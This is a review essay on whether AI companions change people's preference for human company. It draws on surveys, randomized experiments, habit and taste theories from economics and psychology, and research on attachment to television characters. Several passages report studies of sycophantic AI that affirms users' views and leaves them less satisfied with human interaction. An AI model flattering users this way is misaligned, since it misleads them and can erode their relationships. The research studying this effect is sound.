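# Are Human Preferences for Human Company Stable Under AI Companionship?

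## What it would mean for the preference to be stable

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for company, emotional support or personal conversation. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI. A general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini also becomes a companion when its user starts telling it about a quarrel or a bad night. As this use has spread, researchers have begun to ask whether it changes how much people want to be with other people. The question is hard to answer largely because it is difficult to decide what would count as a change.

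Suppose a man has talked to an AI companion most evenings for a year, and now sees his friends about once a month instead of every week. He may have come to prefer the AI to his friends, but other explanations fit the same facts.

The AI may simply be easier to turn to than a person. It is available at two in the morning and requires nothing in return. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that other people are often out of reach when distress arises, late at night or straight after an argument, and that confiding in them risks embarrassment or burdening the friendship. If this ease is the whole explanation, the man's preference is unchanged even though his habits are different, and he would close the app as soon as a friend with a free evening knocked on the door.

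Or his friends have become less satisfying by comparison. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) propose such a mechanism for sycophantic AI, meaning AI that actively affirms the user's views and actions. They suggest that effortless understanding from a machine raises users' expectations of other people. On this account the man himself has changed, because he gets less out of an evening with friends.

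He may also have been withdrawing already. Illness or a low spell could have reduced his social contact and then led him to turn to the AI. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University in the United States, includes answers from people in roughly this position. One respondent lives in isolation because of poor health and relies on AI for social needs. Another enjoys having "someone" to chat with and adds, "I have no friends." The first respondent's isolation seems to have come before the AI use, but the second's lack of friends could have come before or after it.

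AI companionship changes people's preference for human company if it alters their tastes or makes human company less appealing by comparison. If people turn to AI only because it is easier to get, their behaviour changes but their preference does not. People who withdrew from others before using AI may well have changed their preference, but the AI did not cause that change.

### Preference, contact, loneliness and well-being

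The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Here, the preference for human company is the degree to which a person would choose people over an AI, or over being alone, when both options are similarly easy to get. Because the preference is comparative, it can change if a person comes to value the AI more, even if they value their friends as much as before.

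The condition on cost is needed because, without it, every convenience of AI would count as a change in preference. A commuter who takes the bus after petrol doubles in price has not come to like buses. Waiting and travel are plainly costs, but fear of judgement is harder to classify. If someone keeps a worry from his brother because he dreads the reaction, we could count that dread as a cost of his brother's company, or just as naturally conclude that he enjoys the company less. Reasonable people could classify it differently, and this explains some of the disagreement over whether AI changes preferences.

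Contact is behaviour, meaning how often someone sees people and for how long. Displacement occurs when time or talk with an AI replaces time or talk with people, whether or not any preference has changed.

The World Health Organization (WHO) describes loneliness as the pain of a gap between the connections a person wants and those they have, and reserves "social isolation" for an objective lack of connections, as The New Times reported in *Loneliness tied to early death, says WHO*. WHO estimates in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide. Under WHO's definition, if the man feels less lonely after his year with the AI, he may have gained something that feels like connection, or he may want less connection than before. Researchers studying AI companions therefore can't tell from a falling loneliness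 score alone whether a person's preference for human company is stable or collapsing.

Well-being is also separate from preference, because people can want more of something that does them no good. In the largest trial so far of warm, relationship-seeking AI, participants' wish for AI company grew, but their psychological health did not improve.

### Choice, satisfaction and need

A change in the preference could be a change in whether people choose a person or an AI, in how much satisfaction they get from human contact, or in their underlying need for contact. Each requires a different measurement.

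Researchers measure the choice by offering people both options and asking them to pick one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant. They also rated each option separately. In two of the studies, they then had a five-minute text conversation and answered again. Both partners were equally available, so waiting and travel could not affect the choice, but the risk of being judged still could.

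People's stated preferences depend heavily on how the question is worded. In those studies, "human" meant a stranger, and most participants chose the AI. In a separate month-long study, the same team asked about talking to "a human" without saying who, and at the start more people favoured the human. Shi and colleagues suspect that respondents had friends or a therapist in mind. Someone who would rather tell a chatbot than a stranger about a divorce may still prefer to tell a sister. The month-long study also asked about AI and humans in separate questions, which helps to distinguish a growing desire to talk to AI from a shrinking desire to talk to people.

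All of these are stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose. The team concedes that such answers may not match what people do, and that an answer given minutes after a pleasant conversation may reflect that conversation more than any lasting change.

Studies need to ask about satisfaction separately from time spent with others, because a person may see people as much as before but enjoy it a little less. Ibrahim and colleagues used separate questions for how satisfied people were with their real-world social interactions and how much time they spent with others.

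The need for contact is the hardest to observe. The man could pick the AI tonight and find his friends dull, yet still need people as much as ever, just as someone who fills up on biscuits still needs protein. Evidence about need comes from taking contact away and seeing whether people crave it and look for it afterwards. Surveys of AI users rarely measure this need, and theories of belonging generally treat it as a basic human motive. If the man's choices changed but his need did not, the change would probably be easier to reverse, but in the meantime he would be going without something he needs and no longer seeks.

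A stable preference would mean that someone who has spent a year with an AI chooses, enjoys and needs human company about as much as they would have without the AI. Comparing that person's preferences before and after the year will not establish this, because sociability also changes with age, work and children.

### How many adults use AI for company

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults whose make-up matched the census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those who reported any such use, 68% named a general assistant such as ChatGPT and 5% named an AI designed for companionship. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, specifies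 this base in a figure note in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and adds that respondents could select several products.

Enock and Margetts (2026) give a newer British figure in *Large Language Models in the UK*, based on an online survey of 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among people who used large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) at least weekly, 31% turned to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support. These weekly users made up about 68% of the sample, so the 31% amounts to roughly 21% of everyone surveyed, not counting less frequent users who did the same. Enock and Margetts asked a narrower question than Kirk and colleagues did, and the two results do not conflict.

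The figures for dedicated companion products are harder to reconcile. Enock and Margetts found that 20% of their sample had tried one, while the earlier survey's figure, 5% of a third, works out to under 2%. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since Enock and Margetts asked whether people had ever used such a product and the earlier survey asked only about the past year. Nearly a third of those who had tried one had done so only once or twice. The online panel was also unusually educated and at ease with technology. Even so, the gap is large enough that neither figure deserves much weight alone.

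American estimates vary with the definition. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share seeking emotional support at one in five among adults under 30. Few respondents thought that chatbots affected their relationships either way, though people are bad at noticing slow changes in themselves.

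The Imagining the Digital Future Center counted 27% of American adult internet users as companion users, but its definition included amusement, and 66% of the group had used a chatbot to entertain themselves. Only 20% had turned to one when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's figure for companionship. In this group too, far more people had used ChatGPT (83%) than Character.AI (8%). When asked whom they would rather have a conversation with, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI and 27% valued both similarly. The survey recorded stated preferences at one point in time among people who already use AI in this way, so it cannot show whether the 11% used to answer differently.

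The dominance of general assistants matters because much of the exposure is unplanned. Shi and colleagues describe a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. AI companies report that around 3% of conversations with general assistants involve emotional support. So any effect on preferences would reach people who never looked for a companion.

### How to read the studies

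Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of AI companions see their friends less. The AI may have drawn them away, their solitude may have led them to the AI, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) reviews evidence that people's responses to chatbots vary with their loneliness, personality and attachment style (their habitual way of forming close bonds). People who take to an AI companion are therefore likely to differ from other people before they start, so the survey would find an association even if the AI had no effect on them.

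Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets what. After asking participants which partner they wanted, Shi and colleagues gave them a human or an AI at random, so that some who had asked for a person got a machine. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in loneliness, in personality and in traits that nobody thought to measure. A later difference between them, if it is larger than chance would readily produce, is then an effect of the assignment. (Researchers call such a difference statistically significant, which does not mean that it is big.)

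The meaning of a study's result depends on what the control group does instead of receiving the treatment. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to use a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral AI. This comparison isolates the effect of sycophancy, but it does not show whether using an AI is worse than using none.

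The same result can illustrate Cohen's d, the usual measure of how large a difference is. Satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. The difference is 0.19 and the reported d is 0.20, so the standard deviation must be a little under one point. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group will be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

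For yes-or-no outcomes researchers often report an odds ratio. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its not happening:

- after talking to an AI: 0.701 / 0.299 ≈ 2.34
- after talking to a person: 0.455 / 0.545 ≈ 0.83
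- odds ratio: 2.34 / 0.83 ≈ 2.8

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. 70.1% is only about one and a half times 45.5%, so 2.8 should not be read as "nearly three times as likely". Odds ratios also depend on their unit. Enock and Margetts report 0.74 for the link between age and seeking emotional support, which means 26% lower odds for each extra decade. Kirk and colleagues report 0.98 for a similar question, which looks like almost no effect because it is per year, but it compounds to about 0.8 over ten years.

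Attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends, can bias the results even when participants were randomly assigned. If the people who grow bored with an AI drop out, those who remain will look more attached than the full group was. The risk is greatest when the groups being compared lose different numbers or kinds of people. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of the 2,028 participants finished, which is good given that they were asked to have a conversation every weekday.

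Even a well-run trial can include comparisons that are not randomized. Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people from the same pool to talk to the AI once, and 87% of them returned a month later. Within each study, people were randomly assigned a version of the AI, but they were not randomly assigned to the long or short study. The team therefore labels the comparison between a month of use and a single conversation as non-causal.

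## Theories of the desire for company and what each predicts

Psychologists and economists had theories of why people seek company and how tastes form long before anyone could confide in a chatbot. These theories make different predictions about whether someone who talks to an AI most evenings will keep wanting their friends' company. Hardly any of the founding texts mention AI, so each prediction requires extending the original theory, and a failed prediction may discredit only the extension.

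### The need to belong

Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, argued that people have an innate drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. To satisfy it, a person needs frequent, mostly pleasant contact with a few others, within a stable bond of concern for each other's welfare. Pleasant contact with a series of strangers is not enough, and neither is a loving marriage to someone who is always abroad. Baumeister and Leary call it a need because they expect people who go without to suffer in their health or adjustment, beyond passing distress. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, restate it as a motive that probably evolved because it helped humans survive and reproduce.

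Baumeister and Leary's theory includes two claims that matter for AI. The first, satiation, is that people who have enough close relationships should look less hard for new ones. Baumeister and Leary cite research in which most of the average student's meaningful interactions were with the same six people. The second, substitution, is that one relationship can to some extent replace another. For example, women in prison formed make-believe families in which inmates played parents, children and husbands, but they still worked hard to keep the bond with their real children outside. Baumeister and Leary did not regard either claim as strongly supported. New couples see less of their old friends, which looks like substitution, but they may just have less time.

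An AI that took one of these places could easily provide frequent and pleasant contact, but concern is harder to provide. Baumeister and Leary report several signs that people do better when caring is mutual. In one study of friendship, satisfaction followed the sum of what people received and gave, although self-interested people should have been happiest receiving much and giving little. In studies of unrequited love, both the lover and the loved found the experience unpleasant. But Baumeister and Leary also allow that mutual concern may be desirable without being essential, and that the deciding factor may be whether people perceive that someone has lasting concern for them. If so, users who believe that their AI cares about them could meet the condition even if it feels nothing, while users who think of it as software could not, however kind its replies. This goes further than the original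 theory, which described a need directed at other human beings.

In this theory, the man's underlying need is the same whether or not he experiences the AI as a caring partner, but his behavior differs. If he does experience it that way, the theory predicts that he will seek out his friends less without feeling lonely, and will start looking for people again if he loses the AI. If he doesn't, he has company without a bond, and the theory predicts that he will go on wanting people much as before.

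Satiation can also be short-term and require no bond. In an experiment that Baumeister and Leary describe, an interviewer praised children for whatever they said about themselves. Praise normally improved children's performance on a task, but it had no effect after this interview. Children who had spent a short time alone responded to praise more strongly than usual. A sycophantic AI praises people much as the interviewer did, so an hour with one might reduce a person's desire for approval from friends that evening, though these experiments give no reason to expect a lasting change.

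Baumeister and Leary say their theory would be refuted if many people lived happy, healthy lives in social isolation. AI companions complicate this test. If someone thrives for years with only an AI to talk to, a critic can say that this person never needed people, and a defender can reply that the AI met the need. Unless researchers decide in advance whether an AI companion counts as a relationship, the theory will fit the results whether or not such people thrive.

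### Stable tastes or tastes shaped by experience

Economists have disagreed about whether tastes change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as fixed and much the same in everyone. They argued that when behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes that explains it.

To apply this to addiction they had to widen the idea of a price. In their model people want things that they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. Their main example is the appreciation of music:

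M = M(t, S)

Here M is the appreciation a listener gets, t is the time spent on music and S is skill built up through past listening, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. A practised listener gets more out of an hour, so each unit of appreciation takes less time and its "shadow price" falls. He therefore consumes more music appreciation although his taste for it hasn't changed. They call this beneficial addiction. In harmful addiction, such as to heroin, past euphoria reduces the capacity for euphoria, so each further unit takes more of the drug. If the user's demand for euphoria barely responds to its shadow price, he takes more heroin and gets less euphoria.

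Stigler and Becker list close contact with particular people among the things commonly said to be addictive, so their model extends naturally to company. Suppose a man wants to feel understood. After a year of practice, he knows how to get good replies from an AI, which may also have stored much of his history, so feeling understood takes less effort there than it used to. Meanwhile, he may be getting worse at talking to friends. He will choose the AI more often, and Stigler and Becker would say that his preferences haven't changed, only the effort it takes to feel understood by the AI relative to friends. If AI conversation worked like heroin, he would spend more and more hours on it for less comfort.

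In their model, a price rise should sharply reduce use of a beneficially addictive good but only slightly reduce use of a harmfully addictive one, so users' response to a higher subscription price could help tell these cases apart. The model also implies that a lasting change in the environment will affect young people most, because older people have more skill invested in the old ways and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones. Pew's higher figure for emotional support among adults under 30 fits this prediction, but their greater ease with technology would explain it equally well.

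The approach is weak because it can count almost anything as a price. If lost social skill is part of the price of seeing friends, the man's preference for human company stays stable by definition, even if he never rings them again. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. It is useful here in one practical way, since it implies that if lost skill is the problem, practice with people should fix it.

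Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued instead that markets and other economic institutions shape what people want. He counts as a preference any lasting reason for behaviour, including habits and values, and he offers a test that Stigler and Becker's approach lacks. A changed preference carries over to situations other than the one that produced it, whereas a change in behaviour alone may last only as long as the incentives do. A camping trip with his friends, with no phone signal, would test the man's preference. If he enjoys himself and tells them his troubles, the AI had changed only what was convenient for him. If he finds their conversation tiresome and keeps his troubles to himself, his preference has probably changed.

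Bowles describes several ways this could happen. People come to like what they encounter often. They adjust their opinions to fit what they already do, so a man who confides in an AI every night may persuade himself that his friends were never good listeners. They also apply what they learn in one activity to others. In an experiment Bowles cites, less than four hours of assigned tasks shifted participants' attitudes on many subjects, including abstract values about the individual and society, although the experimenters had not mentioned family or way of life.

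He also models a whole population, in which people copy what most others do as well as what works. A trait can then remain common even if people who have it do worse than those who don't. If this applies to AI, confiding in a machine could become and stay normal without making its users better off.

Bowles admits that little of his evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. He was also studying economic institutions, which impose patterns of interaction on whole societies, whereas an AI companion changes how one person spends their time. Still, anyone claiming that AI changes preferences would need the kind of evidence in his camping-trip example, and a count of hours spent with the AI cannot provide it.

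### Habit formation

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed consumption capital into a full model of habit, in which use builds up a stock and the stock fades with time. A simple weekly version is:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + a(t)

The man spends a(t) hours with the AI in week t. S(t) is the stock left by earlier use, and d is the share of it that fades each week. A second equation has to specify how the stock affects use. The simplest choice is a straight line:

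a(t) = b + kS(t)

Here b is the number of hours he would spend if he had no habit, and k is the strength of the habit's effect. The following figures are invented. Suppose b is 2 hours and d is 0.5, so that half the stock fades every week, and the man starts with no stock.

| Week | Stock (weak pull, k = 0.25) | Hours (weak pull) | Stock (strong pull, k = 0.6) | Hours (strong pull) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
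| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| 11 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 31.9 | 21.1 |

In week 3 of the weak case, for instance, half of the previous stock of 2.0 remains, and adding the 2.5 hours from week 2 to that 1.0 gives a new stock of 3.5.

Use levels off whenever k is smaller than d. The stock stops growing at b/(d − k), which is 2/0.25 = 8, and the man then spends 4 hours a week with the AI, twice what he would without the habit. When k is larger than d, the stock adds new use faster than it fades, and his hours climb until something outside the equations, such as work or sleep, stops them. The two cases look similar for the first few weeks, so researchers could easily mistake one for the other in a short study.

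Becker and Murphy's own, more elaborate model assumes that consumers foresee how today's use will affect them later. When the habit is strong, there can be a tipping point below which use falls to zero and above which it rises to a high level and stays there. They therefore expect highly addictive goods to have many abstainers and many heavy users, with few people in between. A stressful event such as divorce or unemployment can push someone past the tipping point, and the habit may then outlast the stress. If AI companionship works like this, the average across all users will describe very few of them.

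If the man with the weak habit has settled at a stock of 8 and then loses access to the AI for three weeks, his stock halves each week, to 4, 2 and 1. When access returns, he spends only 2.25 hours with the AI in the first week, then gradually moves back towards 4 hours a week.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report a similar pattern for social media in *Digital addiction*. In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour by which participants reduced their use. During the three paid weeks, the group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This is good evidence that an online pastime can form a habit. The habit may be stronger or weaker with AI companions, since social media connect people with other people.

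Allcott and colleagues point out that a habit may reflect learning that benefits the user. They reserve the word "addiction" for habit combined with a self-control problem, where people use more of something than they would have chosen in advance. To detect this, they offered another randomly chosen group an app that could block social media after a daily limit set by the user. Of those offered the app, 89% chose to use it, and social media use fell by 16%. An AI company could make the same offer to its users, and their response would be a better measure of unwanted use than total hours.

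The weekly equations have no term for friends, but Becker and Murphy include other people among the things to which a person can become addicted, so seeing friends can have a stock of its own. If the AI takes over evenings that used to go to friends, that stock shrinks and the person wants their company less. A switch made for convenience would then have led to a change in preference. Taking the AI away would not reverse that change at once, because the habit of seeing friends would have to build up again.

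### Liking and wanting

People sometimes pursue something harder without enjoying it more, whereas the habit model treats use as a sign that it has become more appealing. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews a theory, first published in 1993, of how wanting can grow without liking. Wanting is the drive to get a reward, and it depends on brain systems that use dopamine. Liking is the pleasure of having the reward, and it depends on smaller, more fragile systems that do not need dopamine, as *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016) explains. In some vulnerable people, drugs make the wanting system more sensitive for a long time, so these people crave the drug more and more without enjoying it more.

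If AI conversation had this effect, the man would open the app more often, perhaps whenever a notification arrived, but be no happier when he closed it. He might still enjoy seeing his friends but not arrange to see them, because the AI drew his attention more strongly. If he lost the AI, he might crave it for a long time, especially when something reminded him of it.

Robinson and Berridge's theory is about drugs, which act on the brain directly. They discuss a possible role for sensitization in behavioural addictions, and AI conversation would at most belong in that category. The theory also concerns only some individuals, so it gives no reason to expect most users to want AI conversation without enjoying it. For research on AI companions, it is mainly useful as a warning about measurement. Researchers who ask only whether people want to talk to the AI again cannot tell whether they enjoy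 it, and neither can a company by counting return visits.

### Comparison standards

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that a man can also lose interest in his friends because the AI has raised the standard by which he judges them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he expects an evening with his brother to be a 5 out of 10, rates it a 6, and goes home pleased. If months with the AI raise his expectation to 7, the same evening disappoints him, even though his brother is just as attentive.

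The AI could also affect him by being an alternative to his friends. Baumeister and Leary cite work on couples suggesting that people are more likely to leave a relationship when they have a good prospect of another. In the same way, the AI can draw the man away from friends who satisfy him as much as ever. This effect ends when the AI is no longer available, whereas raised expectations should persist at least until enough ordinary conversations lower them.

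Both versions assume that a user compares the AI with his friends. People don't usually think their friends are slow because a calculator is fast, and a user who thinks of the AI as software may never judge his brother by its standard. People may also value effort itself. A friend who gets out of bed at two in the morning to answer the phone has shown that he cares, and an AI that is always available cannot show it in that way. The friendship study in which satisfaction rose with giving as well as receiving gives this idea some support. An effortless listener might therefore lead some users to value a friend's effort more.

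If comparison is responsible, the damage to people's desire for human company should depend on how understanding the AI seems, and a blunt or argumentative AI should do little harm. The habit model instead predicts harm from any AI that a person uses often enough.

### Displacement and stimulation

According to the displacement hypothesis, time spent with an AI companion must replace time spent on something else. A man may give up some time with friends, but he may equally give up television, which would leave his friendships unaffected. The AI can also displace conversation. If he has already told it about a bad day at work, he may see his brother as planned and never mention the bad day. If displacement is the only effect, it should reverse once the AI is gone.

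According to the stimulation hypothesis, talking to an AI leads people towards others. Shy users can rehearse a difficult conversation, find words for their feelings, or get encouragement to ring a friend. Baumeister and Leary similarly saw talking to strangers as a way to practise social skills before forming closer ties. On Stigler and Becker's account, practice with the AI would reduce the time and effort needed to enjoy human company. But it is doubtful how much of the skill would transfer, because an AI that never takes offence offers no practice in making up after a quarrel.

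Both hypotheses can be true of different people. Someone with no friends may gain from practice with an AI without giving up any time with friends, while someone with a full social life has less to learn and could lose some of that time. A study could therefore find an average effect of zero even if one group gained and the other lost, so it needs to record how much company people had at the start.

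The theories make the following predictions about someone who starts talking to an AI every day. "Choice of partner" means whether they talk to a person or the AI when both are equally available.

| Theory | Choice of partner | Satisfaction with people | Time with people | When the AI is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need to belong, if the AI feels like a caring bond | AI more often | Lower with new acquaintances | Falls | Distress, then a search for people |
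| Need to belong, if it does not | People, as before | Unchanged | Unchanged | Little change |
| Stable tastes | Whichever takes less effort and skill | Falls if social skill fades | Follows relative cost | Recovers as skill returns |
| Experience-shaped preferences | AI more often | Falls | Falls | Change persists in new settings |
| Habit formation | AI more often as use builds up | No direct prediction | Falls if the AI takes friends' hours | Pull of the AI fades gradually |
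| Wanting without liking | AI more often, without more enjoyment | Unchanged | Falls | Craving, especially after reminders |
| Comparison standards | AI more often | Falls, most with a very agreeable AI | Falls | Disappointment lingers, then eases |
| Displacement | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | Recovers |
| Stimulation | People more often | Rises | Rises | Gains last if the skills transfer |

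## Attachments to television characters and other stand-ins for company

Television offers a partial test of these theories, because people have grown attached to its characters for decades. A regular viewer of the evening news may talk back to the presenter, miss her when she is on holiday and grieve when she retires, although she does not know he exists. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of such one-sided "para-social interaction" in a 1956 essay. According to AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction*, they observed radio and television personalities and ran no experiments.

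Such viewing can create an attachment called a parasocial bond. This is one kind of social surrogate, which is something other than present human company that gives a feeling of belonging. *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities* (Gabriel, Valenti and Young, 2016) also lists favourite novels, comfort food and photographs of friends as surrogates. It cites American time-use figures showing that adults spend 13% of their leisure time socialising and 56% watching television and films. Television viewing also rose as Americans began to spend less time with each other. Television may have displaced time together, but a national trend can't show that it did, let alone that people had come to want less company.

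A stand-in for company might soothe someone who feels lonely or rejected, but it might also make that person less inclined to look for real company afterwards. Researchers have tested many times whether stand-ins soothe people, but only a handful of studies have examined later interest in real company.

### Whether surrogates soothe

Gardner, Pickett and Knowles (2005) used the term "social snacking" for the way a friend's photograph or an old letter tides a lonely person over, as a snack does before dinner. In *Imaginary Friends* (2009), Butler and Pickett applied the same comparison to favourite television shows. The comparison leaves open whether such surrogates reduce the desire for human company or only help someone get by until they have it, since a snack can either spoil an appetite or tide someone over until the meal.

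The best-known experiments are in *Social surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009). The first study surveyed undergraduates (701, according to the University at Buffalo), who reported turning to favourite programmes when they felt lonely and feeling less lonely while watching them. They did not report this about watching whatever happened to be on. In a second study, arousing people's need to belong led them to spend longer describing a favourite programme, but not other programmes.

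The third study tested this soothing effect directly. Participants wrote about a conflict with someone close to them, then half wrote about their favourite programme and half about watching whatever was on. Recalling the conflict lowered people's mood and self-esteem and made them feel more rejected, but Gabriel and colleagues report that these effects disappeared among those who wrote about their favourite programme, even though they didn't watch it.

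A favourite programme is also more fun than a random one, so pleasure alone might explain the result. The fourth study gave some evidence against this. Participants completed word fragments such as "rej", which could become "reject" or "rejoin". Those who had thought about a favourite programme produced fewer words related to rejection than those who had recalled a happy event that did not involve other people.

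Later experiments with similar writing tasks have been less encouraging. *Chicken soup really is good for the soul* (Troisi and Gabriel, 2011) had found that comfort food worked in the same way for people with a secure attachment style, who find it easy to trust those close to them. After recalling a fight, these people scored 1.47 on a loneliness scale if they wrote about a comfort food and 1.94 if they wrote about a new food. *Is comfort food really good for the soul?* (Ong, IJzerman and Leung, 2015) repeated the experiment with 366 Americans, 198 students in Singapore and 176 in the Netherlands, and did not find the predicted pattern in any group. The Americans came closest, at 1.81 against 2.14, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The two Dutch averages were identical, and in Singapore those who wrote about comfort food were slightly lonelier.

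A dissertation study, *Can Recalling A Game with Social Surrogates Replenish Belonging?*, adapted the television experiment to video games. After writing about a rejection, 359 players wrote either about a game with a story and characters or about one without, such as Tetris. Belonging then averaged 6.37 in the group that wrote about characters and 6.27 in the other, a very small difference (Cohen's d = 0.05). But players who wrote about a game without characters felt as much belonging at the end as at the start, so the rejection essay seems to have caused no lasting loss of belonging for the characters to reverse.

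The evidence that surrogates comfort people is thus weaker than the original experiments suggested, but people do believe that parasocial bonds help them. *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* (Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that ten YouTube creators promoted in their videos. In one part, 1,688 people rated how well someone close to them, an acquaintance, a YouTuber they felt they knew and a YouTuber they hardly knew met emotional needs, such as cheering them up when sad. They rated the close person highest, but rated the familiar YouTuber above the acquaintance. A second survey of 501 British and American adults produced the same ranking, which also held for celebrities and fictional characters.

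The instructions partly produced this result by requiring participants to name an acquaintance they would be unlikely to confide in and a YouTuber they might want to confide in. Participants also rated the two as equally responsive, although a YouTuber in a video cannot respond.

In a third study, 896 people recalled a close person either hurting or supporting them, and then rated their favourite YouTuber. Lotun and colleagues expected those who recalled being hurt to see the YouTuber as more responsive to their needs, but on average they did not. Those with high self-esteem did, though the effect was small.

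Surrogates may also be least helpful to the people most drawn to them. Gabriel and colleagues describe a survey in which trauma survivors were more drawn to surrogates when lonely, especially those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In a follow-up experiment, thinking about a meaningful surrogate made trauma survivors without post-traumatic stress disorder feel more connected, but made those with significant symptoms feel worse. If AI companions work the same way, a person's heavy use of one would be poor evidence that it was helping them.

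### When a programme ends

When a series ends or a character leaves, viewers lose their bond with the character, which researchers call a parasocial break-up. More than 52 million Americans watched the last episode of *Friends* in 2004, according to The Conversation's *Have you either felt a sense of loss*. Eyal and Cohen (2006), in *When good friends say goodbye*, surveyed 279 students after it aired. The best predictor of a student's distress was the strength of their bond with their favourite character. Commitment to the show and loneliness also predicted distress.

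Julie Lather and Emily Moyer-Gusé questioned more than 400 college students about a writers' strike that temporarily stopped new television episodes in 2008. Scientific American's *Loss of TV Friends Can Cause Distress* reports that students who watched for companionship were the most distressed by the interruption. Adam Gerace studied fans of the Australian serial *Neighbours* after it ended. In *Fans of long-running TV show experienced grief* (2024), he suggests that their grief resembled grief for a lost partner or friend.

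This distress is good evidence that viewers valued the bond, but they may have valued their friends just as much. A better test would be what viewers replaced the bond with, since people who lose a bond that was meeting their need to belong should look for another. Eyal and Cohen asked about viewing habits, attitudes to the show and loneliness. They did not measure whether the most upset students then saw more of their friends or found another series.

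### Television and satisfaction with friends

Satoshi Kanazawa, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2002 that viewers partly mistake television characters for friends. Human minds evolved long before television, he reasoned, so viewers should have trouble telling the people on screen from people they know. He analysed the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, and found that people who watched certain kinds of television were more satisfied with their friendships, as if they had more friends and saw them more often.

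Jeremy Freese, a sociologist, challenged the finding in a reply, *Imaginary imaginary friends?* The dispute concerned people's satisfaction with their friendships relative to their satisfaction with life in general. This adjustment matters because contented people tend to rate everything highly, including their friends. Freese questioned whether television had a significant effect once the adjustment was made properly. Kanazawa (2003) answered that the result depended on which measure of life satisfaction one used. He meant this as a defence, but this dependence makes the finding weak support for so large a claim.

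Even if the association between watching television and satisfaction with friends were firm, it could have more than one explanation. Television might make people feel they have enough friends, or people who are happy with their friends might feel free to spend an evening watching television. In either case, being satisfied with friends is different from wanting to see them. People who feel they have enough friends may stop looking for new ones, as Baumeister and Leary's idea of satiation predicts, or they may be keener to see the ones they have.

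The association counts against the fear that AI companions will raise people's standards for their friends. If stand-ins for company had that effect, heavy viewers should be less satisfied with their friends. But television characters never listen to the viewer, so they are unlikely to make friends seem like poor listeners, whereas an attentive AI could.

### Whether surrogates reduce the search for people

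According to ScienceBlog, when Derrick and colleagues published their experiments, they left open whether surrogates fulfil the need to belong or only suppress it. Gabriel and colleagues have compared surrogates with coca leaves and diet drugs, which suppress hunger without feeding anyone. A person whose need to belong has been suppressed might stop seeking company while still lacking it. The four television experiments could not detect this because none measured whether participants sought out people afterwards. Lotun and colleagues also concede that they never tested parasocial relationships in direct competition with real ones.

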